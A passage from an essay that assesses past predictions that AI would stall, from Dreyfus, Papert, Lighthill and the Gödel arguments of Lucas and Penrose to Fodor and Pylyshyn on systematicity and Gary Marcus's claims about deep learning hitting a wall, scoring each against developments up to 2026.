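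The 1965 text mostly supports a broader reading, that Dreyfus was objecting to digital computers in general. He wrote there that a digital computer lacks ambiguity tolerance "by definition", which would apply to any style of programming. He wrote that machines able to handle the non-formal area "could not be digital computers", and that the long-term hope lay in non-digital ones. He also rejected learning and brain simulation, the two alternatives that would have to remain open if he objected only to rule-based programs. He argued that learning a language already takes the human abilities that programs lack, and that simulating a brain was impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take too long. In a 1967 article, he repeated that his target was the digital computer, the only all-purpose information-processing device that anyone knew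 how to design.

The best defense of Dreyfus is that a neural network is a different kind of machine, which a digital computer only imitates, so the new kind of computer he was waiting for did arrive. But he had considered imitation and dismissed it because he assumed it would require calculating the brain's physics and chemistry. Simple units with adjustable connections turned out to be enough. Muehlhauser's reading describes well what Dreyfus had evidence for, but the broad reading fits what Dreyfus wrote in 1965.

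Armstrong and colleagues admire the report almost as much as Muehlhauser does, but they read its broad claims literally. They call Dreyfus's points about ambiguity, context and unconscious recognition astonishingly prescient for 1965, but think he went wrong by pushing his predictions to extremes. Their counterexamples include computers that beat everyone at chess and at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. They also think that people in 1965 had good reason to doubt an outsider who contradicted the experts, though the experts should have considered that he might be right. Both reviews came out several years before ChatGPT. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues could say only that computers translated most passages understandably, so Dreyfus's claim about everyday language looked stronger then than it does now.

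### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who was then working on *Perceptrons* with Minsky at MIT, wrote the most detailed early reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). The memo is often insulting, but its main argument is strong. Papert argued that Dreyfus would think of one way to program a task, see that it wouldn't work, and conclude that no program could do the task.

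Dreyfus argued that no machine could search an enormous list of facts for the one that settled an ambiguity. That would be a serious problem if the machine had to read every entry, but an ordered list can be searched without doing so, as people do when they look up a number in a telephone directory. Programmers already had better methods than alphabetical order.

Papert answered Dreyfus's argument about words and context with a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. By Dreyfus's reasoning, nobody could solve them, since finding x requires y and finding y requires x. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1, which shows that two things can determine each other without creating a vicious circle. Interpreting real sentences is much harder, and Papert did not claim that anyone had solved that problem. Transformers now deal with it by giving each word a provisional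 list of numbers and repeatedly adjusting that list based on other words.

He also accused Dreyfus of comparing computers with superhuman people. A machine that ignores some facts about a horse race will sometimes lose to an intelligent person, but so will any other intelligent person. If Dreyfus meant only that no machine would be infallible, he was right, but that was no reason for AI researchers to worry.

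Papert's most damaging objection was that Dreyfus's theory of computing "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had said that programs did well at checkers and badly at chess because a checkers program could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven. Since 7²⁰ is roughly 80,000 trillion, a machine that examined a million sequences a second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. If Dreyfus meant "twenty or fewer", the statement was also true of chess and so could not explain why programs did better at checkers.

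Papert then argued that even if existing computers were too small for these tasks, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed, and that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade. A factor of a million was realistic, since Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a Samsung phone from 2015 does arithmetic 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, which ran one of the early chess programs. Papert went too far in saying that Dreyfus never considered capacity, because Dreyfus wrote in his report that only experiment could show how far faster machines would extend the limits of what programs could do. But Dreyfus still guessed that the limit was near, and he didn't estimate how much extra speed would help.

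Papert also objected to the evidence. Dreyfus had taken most of his examples from a 1963 anthology of early work, and some were out of date. In 1965 he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Two years later Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A computing newsletter printed the game with his sentence underneath. Dreyfus complained that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. That is a fair reading, and one game against a philosopher doesn't show how far computers will get. But Papert then asked a good question, which was whether Greenblatt's program counted as a "significant development". If it didn't, Dreyfus was only denying that computers would play superhumanly well, which researchers did not need to claim. If it did, his method had misled him about chess and might mislead him elsewhere.

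Papert thought a project to build a robot with some intelligence could fail for four reasons: the task might be impossible for any finite machine, nobody might know how to do it yet, it might cost too much, or too few capable people might be working on it. Only the first of these obstacles is permanent. The programs that Dreyfus discussed had each taken less effort than writing a new programming language, so their failures were poor evidence that the task was impossible.

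### Where Papert was wrong

Papert said, "There is no stagnation." He compared AI with aviation. The pioneers of aviation built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later specialists worked on separate problems and might not be able to build one. An outsider could mistake this kind of progress for a halt.

His examples were recent programs. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems written in English, Thomas Evans's solved picture analogies like those in intelligence tests, and Adolfo Guzman's divided a drawing of a scene into separate objects. These were real advances. Dreyfus had claimed that a machine could not see an outline drawing of a cube first as facing one way and then as facing the other, and Papert replied that Guzman's program could easily be made to do so. But each program relied on its subject being narrow. Bobrow's could interpret a sentence because it treated every text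 as a description of an equation.

Nobody managed to combine such programs into one that understood ordinary English. The histories Muehlhauser read generally agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to realise how difficult human-level AI would be. Daniel Crevier writes in one of them that an intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than at the end of the 1960s. Danny Hillis, who first visited the MIT laboratory as a student in 1974, found it growing explosively. A few years later he saw that methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

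Chess programs kept improving, so Papert was right about one of Dreyfus's four fields. He was wrong about language, which matters more for everyday intelligence. He had reasonably complained that Dreyfus never said how to measure progress, but Papert didn't say how either.

Papert also misjudged how a much larger computer would help. He thought intelligence came from a great deal of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so he expected the main obstacles to be money and a shortage of good programmers. He classed as extremists the people who hoped intelligence would emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Faster computers directly improved chess programs but helped hand-written language programs much less. They transformed language processing only when researchers used them to train networks that start with random connections.

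### The 1961 panel

Before Dreyfus wrote his report, people were already arguing about whether to judge AI by existing computers. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who later chaired the ALPAC committee, gave a lecture at MIT on what computers could and could not do. He began by admitting that he was not an expert on computers. In the discussion, which Muehlhauser quotes, McCarthy agreed with Pierce about current applications but called his general picture "almost completely false". "His picture is static," McCarthy said, because it relied on present machines and on some practices that were already obsolete.

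Minsky offered bets about the IBM 704. He thought that with the right program it could read printed letters faster than a person, and would eventually read handwriting faster too. He thought it possible, but doubtful, that a 704 with a larger memory could be as intelligent as a human in fairly broad areas. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce replied. "Will I live so long?" Pierce died in 2002, by which time ordinary computers could read clear print much faster than people.

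McCarthy's objection was sound and applies equally to Dreyfus's report. McCarthy knew that computers would improve, but he could not infer from this how soon they would be intelligent. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that McCarthy founded his Stanford project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Pierce told the panel that he did not know what would happen, and this was a better guide to the next ten years than McCarthy's goal.

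Shannon, who also took part, came closest to predicting what happened. He said that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain exactly, but only if someone could describe the brain in complete detail, and the imitation would probably be very slow. He suspected that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer", in which each function was spread over many components. Dreyfus quoted this passage to support his own view, but he turned Shannon's "may" into a firm claim that such machines could not be digital. Shannon's cautious version has held up much better, because neural networks spread their work over many units, much as he imagined, but run on digital hardware.

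### Dreyfus on neural networks

In 1988, when neural networks had come back into fashion, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described symbolic AI as a degenerating programme in Lakatos's sense. They welcomed the revival of Rosenblatt's programme, which they described as using a computer to run a holistic model of an idealised brain. Hubert Dreyfus had ruled out digital computers for everyday language and perception in 1965, but the brothers now directed their main objection at symbolic rules. Muehlhauser's narrow reading fits this later position much better than the original one.

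The brothers still doubted that neural networks would succeed, and wrote that the networks might be getting "a deserved chance to fail". A network has to apply what it has learned to new cases of the same type, but a set of examples doesn't determine what counts as the same type. The number puzzles in intelligence tests have this problem too, since a sequence can continue in several ways and people agree on which is reasonable. If the designer restricts the network to acceptable answers, the intelligence comes from the designer. Without that restriction, the brothers suggested, the network might need the size and structure of a human brain. To learn from its own experience as people do, it would also need human desires and emotions and a body that could be injured.

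Hubert Dreyfus was more pessimistic in 1992, when he reissued his book as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In a new introduction, he called rule-based AI a dead end, though he accepted that nobody had proved it impossible. He thought neural networks would probably fail too.

Language models are strong evidence against the idea that a network can generalise as people do only if it has a humanlike body and humanlike needs. They have neither, but they usually generalise in ways that people find reasonable, probably because they learned from human writing and then from people's judgements of their answers. They also make some mistakes that no person would make, so the brothers were right that good results on the training examples do not guarantee a human sense of what is similar. The brothers' 1988 remarks are too hedged to score. The 1992 forecast was firmer and looked sound ten years later,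 when neural networks were out of favour again, but it had failed by the end of 2026.

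## Claims that no computer could go much further

Dreyfus began with programs that had failed and looked for the reason. Other critics thought they could show from logic or mathematics that no computer would ever match the human mind. People usually count their claims, and the Lighthill report, as predictions that all of AI would stall, but several were narrower, and some put no limit on what computers could do.

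### Taube's complaint

Mortimer Taube was an unusual critic of AI because he had a doctorate in philosophy and had pioneered a method of retrieving documents. In *Computers and Common Sense*, Taube (1961) asked whether there were, or ever would be, machines that could translate languages, learn in the same sense as people, make decisions and carry out any other intelligent operation.

One of Taube's main targets was the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's attempt to write a program that could handle many kinds of problem. *The “General Problem Solver” Does Not Exist* (Garvey, 2021) considers this attack the essence of his criticism. According to *Mortimer Taube’s Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024), Taube thought the program's abstract rules worked in controlled settings but had little to do with how people solve problems in context. He also worried that inflated claims would divert public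 money. If scientists accepted explanations merely because they could be true, he wrote, science would become "indistinguishable from superstition".

Most of this is a complaint about evidence, which was fair in 1961. Taube made a forecast only where he denied that such machines would ever exist, partly on the basis of Gödel's theorem. Whether the forecast was right depends on which ability is tested. If he meant that no computer would translate to a useful standard, he was right after ten years and wrong by 2026. But no test score would settle his claim about learning, because a defender can always say that a neural network trained on billions of sentences does not learn "in the same sense" as a child.

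### The argument from Gödel's theorem

J. R. Lucas gave the argument from logic its best-known form. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A machine works by fixed rules from a fixed starting point. Whatever it can produce as a truth of arithmetic therefore corresponds to a theorem of some formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof.
2. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove it, the system would contradict itself. So the system cannot prove it, which makes the sentence true.
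3. The machine therefore cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as a truth.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So the person's mind is not that machine, and the same reasoning works against any other machine.

Lucas pointed out that adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't defeat his argument, because it produces a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. A rule that keeps adding such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the rule becomes part of the machine and the enlarged system also has a Gödel sentence.

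Most critics attack the fourth step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects their replies. A Gödel sentence is guaranteed to be true only if the system is consistent, so anyone who claims to see that it is true must first know that the machine never contradicts itself. If people are machines, they would have to know this about themselves, but Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Hilary Putnam suggested that people may be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it.

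Paul Benacerraf argued that someone has to understand a machine's program completely to write down its Gödel sentence. People might be machines so complicated that they could never write down their own Gödel sentences. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, so people seem to have blind spots much like the one he found in machines.

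In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve. Lucas's argument requires the first to be true, but Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out the second. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, agrees with Gödel that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is not a machine.

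The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He relied on Alan Turing's related theorem that no single program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. In 1994 he tried to avoid the objections with a new version. Suppose that some formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to a falsehood, so she knows that F is sound too. She also knows that F remains sound when she adds the statement "I am F". She can therefore conclude that the enlarged system's Gödel sentence is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, even though by assumption it captures all of her reasoning. Penrose concluded that no such F exists.

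David Chalmers thinks the weak point in Penrose's argument is the claim that a mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. Drew McDermott gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody found the mistake for 11 years. Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct such slips, and that only the truths they regard as unassailable matter to his argument. McDermott found "unassailable" too vague, and it is hard to see how a mathematician in 1885 could have known that Kempe's theorem was not yet unassailable.

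Penrose inferred that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells) and that explaining it will take new physics. His claim therefore applies to everything that works by computation, but not necessarily to every machine, because an engineer who understood the new physics might build one that did more than compute.

Like Searle's Chinese room, these arguments are hard to judge as predictions, because they don't include a practical task at which machines will fail. Lucas accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question he thought they could not answer niggling and even trivial. His definition of a machine also meant that no achievement could count against him. If a very complex machine answered its Gödel question correctly, he wrote, it would no longer be a machine in his sense, and its builders would have created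 a mind.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that Lucas assumed, without saying so, that a real program behaves more like an ideal reasoner who knows every consequence of its axioms than like a human being. Language models fit this assumption badly. A model's program follows exact rules of arithmetic, but its output is text that includes false statements and corrections of them. A model can also explain why the Gödel sentence of a given system is true if the system is consistent, much as a student would. By the end of 2026, AI systems had settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. These results don't refute Lucas or Penrose, whose arguments were about what minds are, but anyone who concluded from those arguments that computers would make poor mathematicians was wrong.

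### Lighthill's three categories

James Lighthill held Cambridge's Lucasian chair of mathematics and was best known for his work on fluids. He wrote his survey of AI in July 1972, after two months of reading and talking to researchers, and described it as a highly personal view by a lay person. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and comments from four other scientists.

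He divided the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, was work meant to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading typed characters, assembling products or working out a chemical's structure. Category C was the use of computers to test theories about the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called both a bridge and "building robots", lay between them. He used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, so the category included chess programs and Winograd's SHRDLU as well as machines with cameras and arms.

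Lighthill found respectable but disappointing achievements in automation and brain research, and widespread discouragement in robot building. Programs did well only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject. The general-purpose program, which he called AI's long-term goal, seemed "as remote as ever".

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause of the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine the items a program has to consider grows far faster than the number of items.

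Chess shows how quickly this happens. If a player has 30 legal moves in every position, a computer looking one move ahead must examine 30 positions. Looking two moves ahead, counting both players' moves, it must examine 30 × 30, or 900, and looking ten moves ahead, 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion. At a million positions a second, that would take almost 19 years. A computer a thousand times as fast could look only about two moves further in the same time, because each extra pair of moves multiplies the work by 900. Lighthill thought the explosion had rapidly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers in proving theorems, and that it would "violently" oppose any attempt to extend SHRDLU's methods beyond its table of blocks.

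The calculation assumes that the program examines every position, but good chess programs don't. Once a program finds one reply that ruins a move, it can skip all the other replies to that move. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as the full search. If the program considers the best moves first, it examines only about 49 million of the 590 trillion final positions, which takes less than a minute at a million a second. The number still grows exponentially with depth, but the exponent is about half as large, so the same effort reaches roughly twice as far ahead.

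### What Lighthill expected

Lighthill looked ahead 25 years and refused to speculate beyond the end of the century. He expected the field to split, with automation moving closer to engineering and brain research closer to psychology and biology, while robot building lost prestige and then funding. He also made more specific judgements about what machines could do.

| Lighthill's judgement in 1972 | Period | Result |
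|---|---|---|
| Some areas of automation will make very substantial progress | To 1997 | Held |
| Computer studies of the brain will advance substantially | To 1997 | Held, though the measure is loose |
| Robot building will increasingly disappoint | To 1997 | Partly held: general robots did, but chess programs did not |
| No highly general system will learn and handle a large body of knowledge | To 2000 | Held |
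| Machine recognition of handwriting is "completely out of reach" | None given | Failed by the 1990s |
| Programs can learn to recognise speech only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits | None given | Failed by the 1990s |

Lighthill presented the judgement about general systems, his most important forecast, as the usual conclusion of people who had studied the work, and he clearly shared it. He was much closer to the truth than the scientists who had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. But his view was not far from expert opinion. Muehlhauser reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

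Lighthill expected substantial progress in two of his three categories, so it is misleading to describe the report as a prediction that AI would stall. He ruled out only a general-purpose system, and only until 2000. He didn't limit that forecast to programs with hand-written rules, so it counts as a field-wide prediction about one goal, with a deadline. The forecast came true. Language models now fit his description of a general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge, but they arrived two decades after the deadline.

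His opinions about particular technologies were less accurate. Systems learned to read handwritten cheques and transcribe speech using neural networks or statistical models trained on many examples, an approach he thought would fail because of the combinatorial explosion. His count of possible combinations was sound, but a program can learn useful patterns without listing every combination.

Like ALPAC's report, Lighthill's helped cause the funding cuts it forecast, so the cuts are weak evidence of a technical limit. The introduction to the symposium attributes to it a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade, and Muehlhauser quotes a textbook that says the government ended support in all but two universities. Elsewhere, the years from about 1975 to 1985 were boom times, according to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, because the promise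 of applications kept overall funding up.

### McCarthy's review

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, accepted the three categories but wanted category B to stand for basic research. He replied that its purpose was to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not they helped industry or biology.

John McCarthy similarly objected in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”* that Lighthill's scheme had no place for AI's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving in their own right. Chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of nerve cells or transistors, so a researcher can study looking ahead without studying either brains or commercial products. Lighthill had in effect judged this work by how much it helped two other subjects.

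McCarthy also objected that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. Lighthill used the word for human knowledge stored in a program, and wrote that in chess this knowledge lay in the formula for evaluating positions. McCarthy answered that experiments had shown that choosing which moves to examine was even more important, since programs usually erred by never examining a line of play.

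Lighthill had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft as a success of conventional engineering. McCarthy pointed out that these systems relied on radio signals and a straight, clear runway. A plane that had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, and avoid any cows on it, would need AI. This is a good reply because a conventional method that succeeds in prepared conditions shows little about what the harder task needs.

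But McCarthy conceded that AI research had been "only moderately successful", and he criticised colleagues who had announced a general scheme of intelligence and then predicted what computers would achieve with it by certain dates. He expected master-level chess to need a flexible way of giving programs general patterns of play, but he saw no way to set a date by which failure to find one should count as a failure of AI. This was honest about the uncertainty, but it also meant that slow progress could never show he was wrong. Lighthill had given dates, and those he gave for general-purpose systems held up well.

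### Larson on guessing explanations

Two recent books have titles that sound as sweeping as Taube's. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argued that intelligence depends heavily on abduction, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's term for guessing an explanation for something observed. A person who sees a wet street might guess that it has rained, or that a pipe has burst if the neighbouring streets are dry. Rule-based programs perform deduction, which derives conclusions from given premises. Larson identified machine learning with induction, which generalises from examples. He thought that neither deduction nor induction could produce abduction, and that nobody knew how to program it.

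Larson regarded whether human-level AI was possible as an open scientific question. The "myth" of his title was the belief that its arrival was inevitable and that existing methods were already on the way there. His book therefore makes a prediction about rule-based programs and machine learning, but not about machines in general. Its subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*, is easy to misread as a claim about all computers.

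By 2026, language models, which began by learning to predict text, could read an error report, suggest what was probably wrong with a program, test the suggestion and try another if it failed. They could also suggest likely causes for a patient's symptoms. This is abduction if performance is the measure. Larson's defenders can say that the models recombine explanations people have already written, and models do sometimes settle on a familiar cause and ignore a detail that rules it out. But a mechanic who reuses a familiar explanation is still diagnosing the car. The claim that machine learning cannot produce useful guesses of this kind has failed, well before a ten-year check in 2031. Whether existing methods lead to human-level intelligence in every respect is still open.

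### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Elon Musk had said in 2020 that it would do so within five years. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) said the two men expected this to happen "not by 2025, not ever".

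In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) sets out their reasoning with quotations. They argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and its thinking in software. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do, but the brain is a complex system, and nobody can model such systems accurately enough. They conclude that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence, is impossible.

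Landgrebe and Smith argued that two properties of complex systems make the usual models fail. First, averages can mislead. Rolling one die a thousand times gives about the same average as rolling a thousand dice once, so past rolls are a good guide to future ones. Conversations are different because each has its own history and can turn to something nobody has discussed before. Second, what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. A remark at the end of a dinner may refer to a joke from the beginning. They concluded from such features that there is no distribution of conversations from which engineers could sample adequate training material.

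Rapaport objects to the demand for emulation because a program can do what a person does in a different way, as a pocket calculator does when it multiplies. He also doubts that exact prediction is necessary, since people hold conversations and drive cars without it. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport thinks having fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be enough.

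Rapaport's strongest objection is that Landgrebe and Smith often write only that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model the brain, which would not show that future mathematics cannot. Smith told the university that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution greater than the invention of calculus. He added that they were "not holding our breath", which is an opinion about how likely that revolution is rather than a proof. Rapaport also found that a book they cite for their account of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic and denies that they are beyond understanding.

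It helps to separate three of their claims:

| Claim | Scope | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No computer will ever equal human intelligence as a whole | All digital computers | Undecided |
| Training on samples of language cannot give a machine mastery of conversation | One approach | Failed for ordinary conversation |
| Self-driving cars cannot have the reliability of a mathematical proof | All digital computers | Held, but human drivers do not have it either |

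The claim about conversation matters most, because Landgrebe and Smith wrote that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Language models learn from samples of text and can discuss almost any subject at length, including ones that come up unexpectedly. They also use the whole of a long conversation when choosing the next word, so they can converse even when what comes next depends on more than the last step or two. If this counts as mastery, Landgrebe and Smith's standard implies that general intelligence already exists. Otherwise, they need to say what a system would have to do in conversation to show mastery.

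In the revised and expanded second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), Landgrebe and Smith still maintain that human-level AI is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they also apply the argument to large language models such as ChatGPT. They can point out that these models make unpredictable mistakes and that nobody can prove how one will behave in a new situation, which is a serious reason not to leave a model in sole charge of a power station. But engineers can measure and reduce a system's errors without being able to predict each one, so this unpredictability doesn't show that the models must stop improving.

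They were right about Musk's date, since AI had not surpassed human intelligence as a whole by the end of 2025. Because they wrote "never", a single system that matched human intelligence as a whole would refute them, but the lack of one by 2032, ten years after the first edition, would not prove them right.

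## Predictions that neural networks and language models would stall

Landgrebe and Smith wrote about every possible computer, but most critics of neural networks have made narrower predictions. They expected networks to fall short of human abilities and thought that something else, often a mixture of networks and symbols, would get further. Unless the training methods and tools that developers have added in recent years count as a different approach, most of these predictions did badly, which is evidence against the view that predictions about one approach tend to come true.

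### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain a basic feature of human thought that they called systematicity. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and English speakers who understand one of these sentences also understand the other.

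A symbolic theory explains it easily. If the mind stores the thought as LOVES(John, Mary), a relation with two slots, it has all the parts for LOVES(Mary, John). A network doesn't have to work this way, because it may have learned a separate pattern of activity for each whole sentence. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) gives the example of a language with two names and one relation, and therefore four possible sentences. A speaker could use this language perfectly by memorising all four, but memorisation wouldn't explain why no speaker knows only some of them.

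*Connectionism and the language of thought* summarises the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn posed to their opponents. If a network only associates unstructured items with one another, it can't account for much of human thinking. If it combines parts into structured thoughts, it is running a symbol system, and a description of the network only explains how the brain implements that system, much as a description of transistors explains how a chip runs a spreadsheet.

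The argument is about explanation, so it doesn't limit how well a network can perform. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement these abilities, so one network that handles both sentences would not refute them. Critics and defenders can test whether a training method reliably produces such networks without anyone building in symbols. If one did, that would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn.

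The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa replied that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes his example, a machine that has symbols for John, Mary and loving but can represent only John loving Mary. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could build a symbolic system with a gap like this, but say the designer would need an extra rule to create it. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the original argument to a claim about which theory makes systematicity easier to get, and a network with suitable training might get it easily too.

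### What the experiments found

The cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni tested this in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017, published at a conference in 2018). They created SCAN, a small language of commands in which "jump twice and run" means the actions JUMP JUMP RUN. When they split the commands at random between training and testing, networks did almost perfectly. In a harder version, the networks saw "jump" only on its own during training, though they saw other verbs combined with words like "twice". According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), networks of this kind averaged 12.5% on commands that combined "jump" with other words.

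Lake and Baroni compared this with a person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", and can immediately use it in any number of sentences. They thought the best networks of the time still lacked this ability but hoped future networks would have it.

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had trained such a network. They trained a standard transformer on many tiny artificial languages, each with a few worked examples and a question. The examples might show that "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" means three red discs and "kiki" means a blue disc. The network has to work out that "kiki blicket" means three blue discs. Because the meanings change from one language to the next, memorising them doesn't help. The network did about as well as people, and Lake and Baroni wrote that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn.

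Goodale and Mascarenhas found many gaps when they tested the best of these networks. They generated 100 new questions in the language Lake and Baroni had used for evaluation, and tried each one with every pairing of words and colours. The network was always right on 51 of the questions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25. On one question its accuracy was 62% when green was the colour it had not yet seen in combination, but 16% when it was yellow. The rules in its training had produced between two and eight discs, and it could not learn a rule that produced the same disc nine times, or only once. When the researchers trained another network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably handle that length, even though its training had included lengths three and five.

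These failures are serious for a theory of how people think, but they are weaker evidence about AI in general because they concern small networks trained on a single artificial task. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new questions, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds more positive evidence in large language models. It adds that people take shortcuts too, so a network with some human failings may describe human thinking better than a perfect symbol system would.

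Language models have also had a systematicity problem. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33%. When the fact was in the prompt, models could use it in either direction. They therefore handled facts learned in training less systematically than facts in the prompt.

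Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is still open as a claim about explanation. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representations inside the network, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking about the representations. The pessimism about performance was wrong. A user can now tell a language model what "daxy" means, and the model will use the word correctly in new sentences.

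### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus turned the same worry into claims about what networks could do. In a 1997 experiment, he trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks could then repeat some even numbers they had not seen, but they turned 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had never learned to switch on the unit for the last digit. A person sees immediately that the rule is to copy the number. Marcus concluded that networks can generalize between their training examples but not beyond them.

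In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) argued that much larger networks still had this fault, and wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits, including its need for large amounts of data, its trouble with cause and effect, and its tendency to fail when a test differed slightly from the training. He thought deep learning would not reach human-level flexibility alone, so he wanted to combine it with symbols rather than abandon it.

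Most of the ten limits carry the words "thus far", which makes them descriptions of 2018. Marcus went further about common sense. He wrote that such problems "essentially lie outside the scope of what deep learning is appropriate for", and gave examples:

- Is Prince William taller than his baby son?
- Would a polyester shirt do as a salad ingredient?
- After someone pushes a pin into a carrot, which of the two has the hole?

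Language models now answer these easily, along with new questions of the same sort. Marcus also proposed several challenges for the field, including a school science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds. In 2019 the Allen Institute for AI announced that its Aristo program had scored more than 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in such an exam, mostly because of new language models.

Marcus's best-known article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, appeared in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022. By then OpenAI researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a language model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as developers scale it up. Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding, and that the laws were only observations that might not hold forever. "Indeed, we may already be running into scaling limits," he wrote, citing studies in which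 larger models had improved little on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He also described asking GPT-3 about a thirsty person who has stirred a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. The model continued with "drink it. You are now dead."

GPT-4 came out a year later. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which a model picks the most likely ending for an everyday scene, OpenAI reported a score of 95%, compared with 86% for its previous model. If Marcus meant that larger models would soon stop improving at reasoning and common sense, he was wrong.

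Marcus reads the article differently. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in Fortune in February 2025 he argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Much of the article recommends hybrid systems, which supports his reading. But it also suggested that the limits had perhaps already arrived, and anyone who acted on that in 2022 would have missed several years of rapid progress. The claim about pure scaling is very hard to refute, because by 2022 developers were already training language models on human feedback as well as on text.

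### Marcus's bets

Marcus has been unusually willing to name tasks and dates. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that he expected AGI by 2029, Marcus responded with *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* and offered him a bet. The Next Web (2022) printed the terms. Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still not be able to:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
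- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
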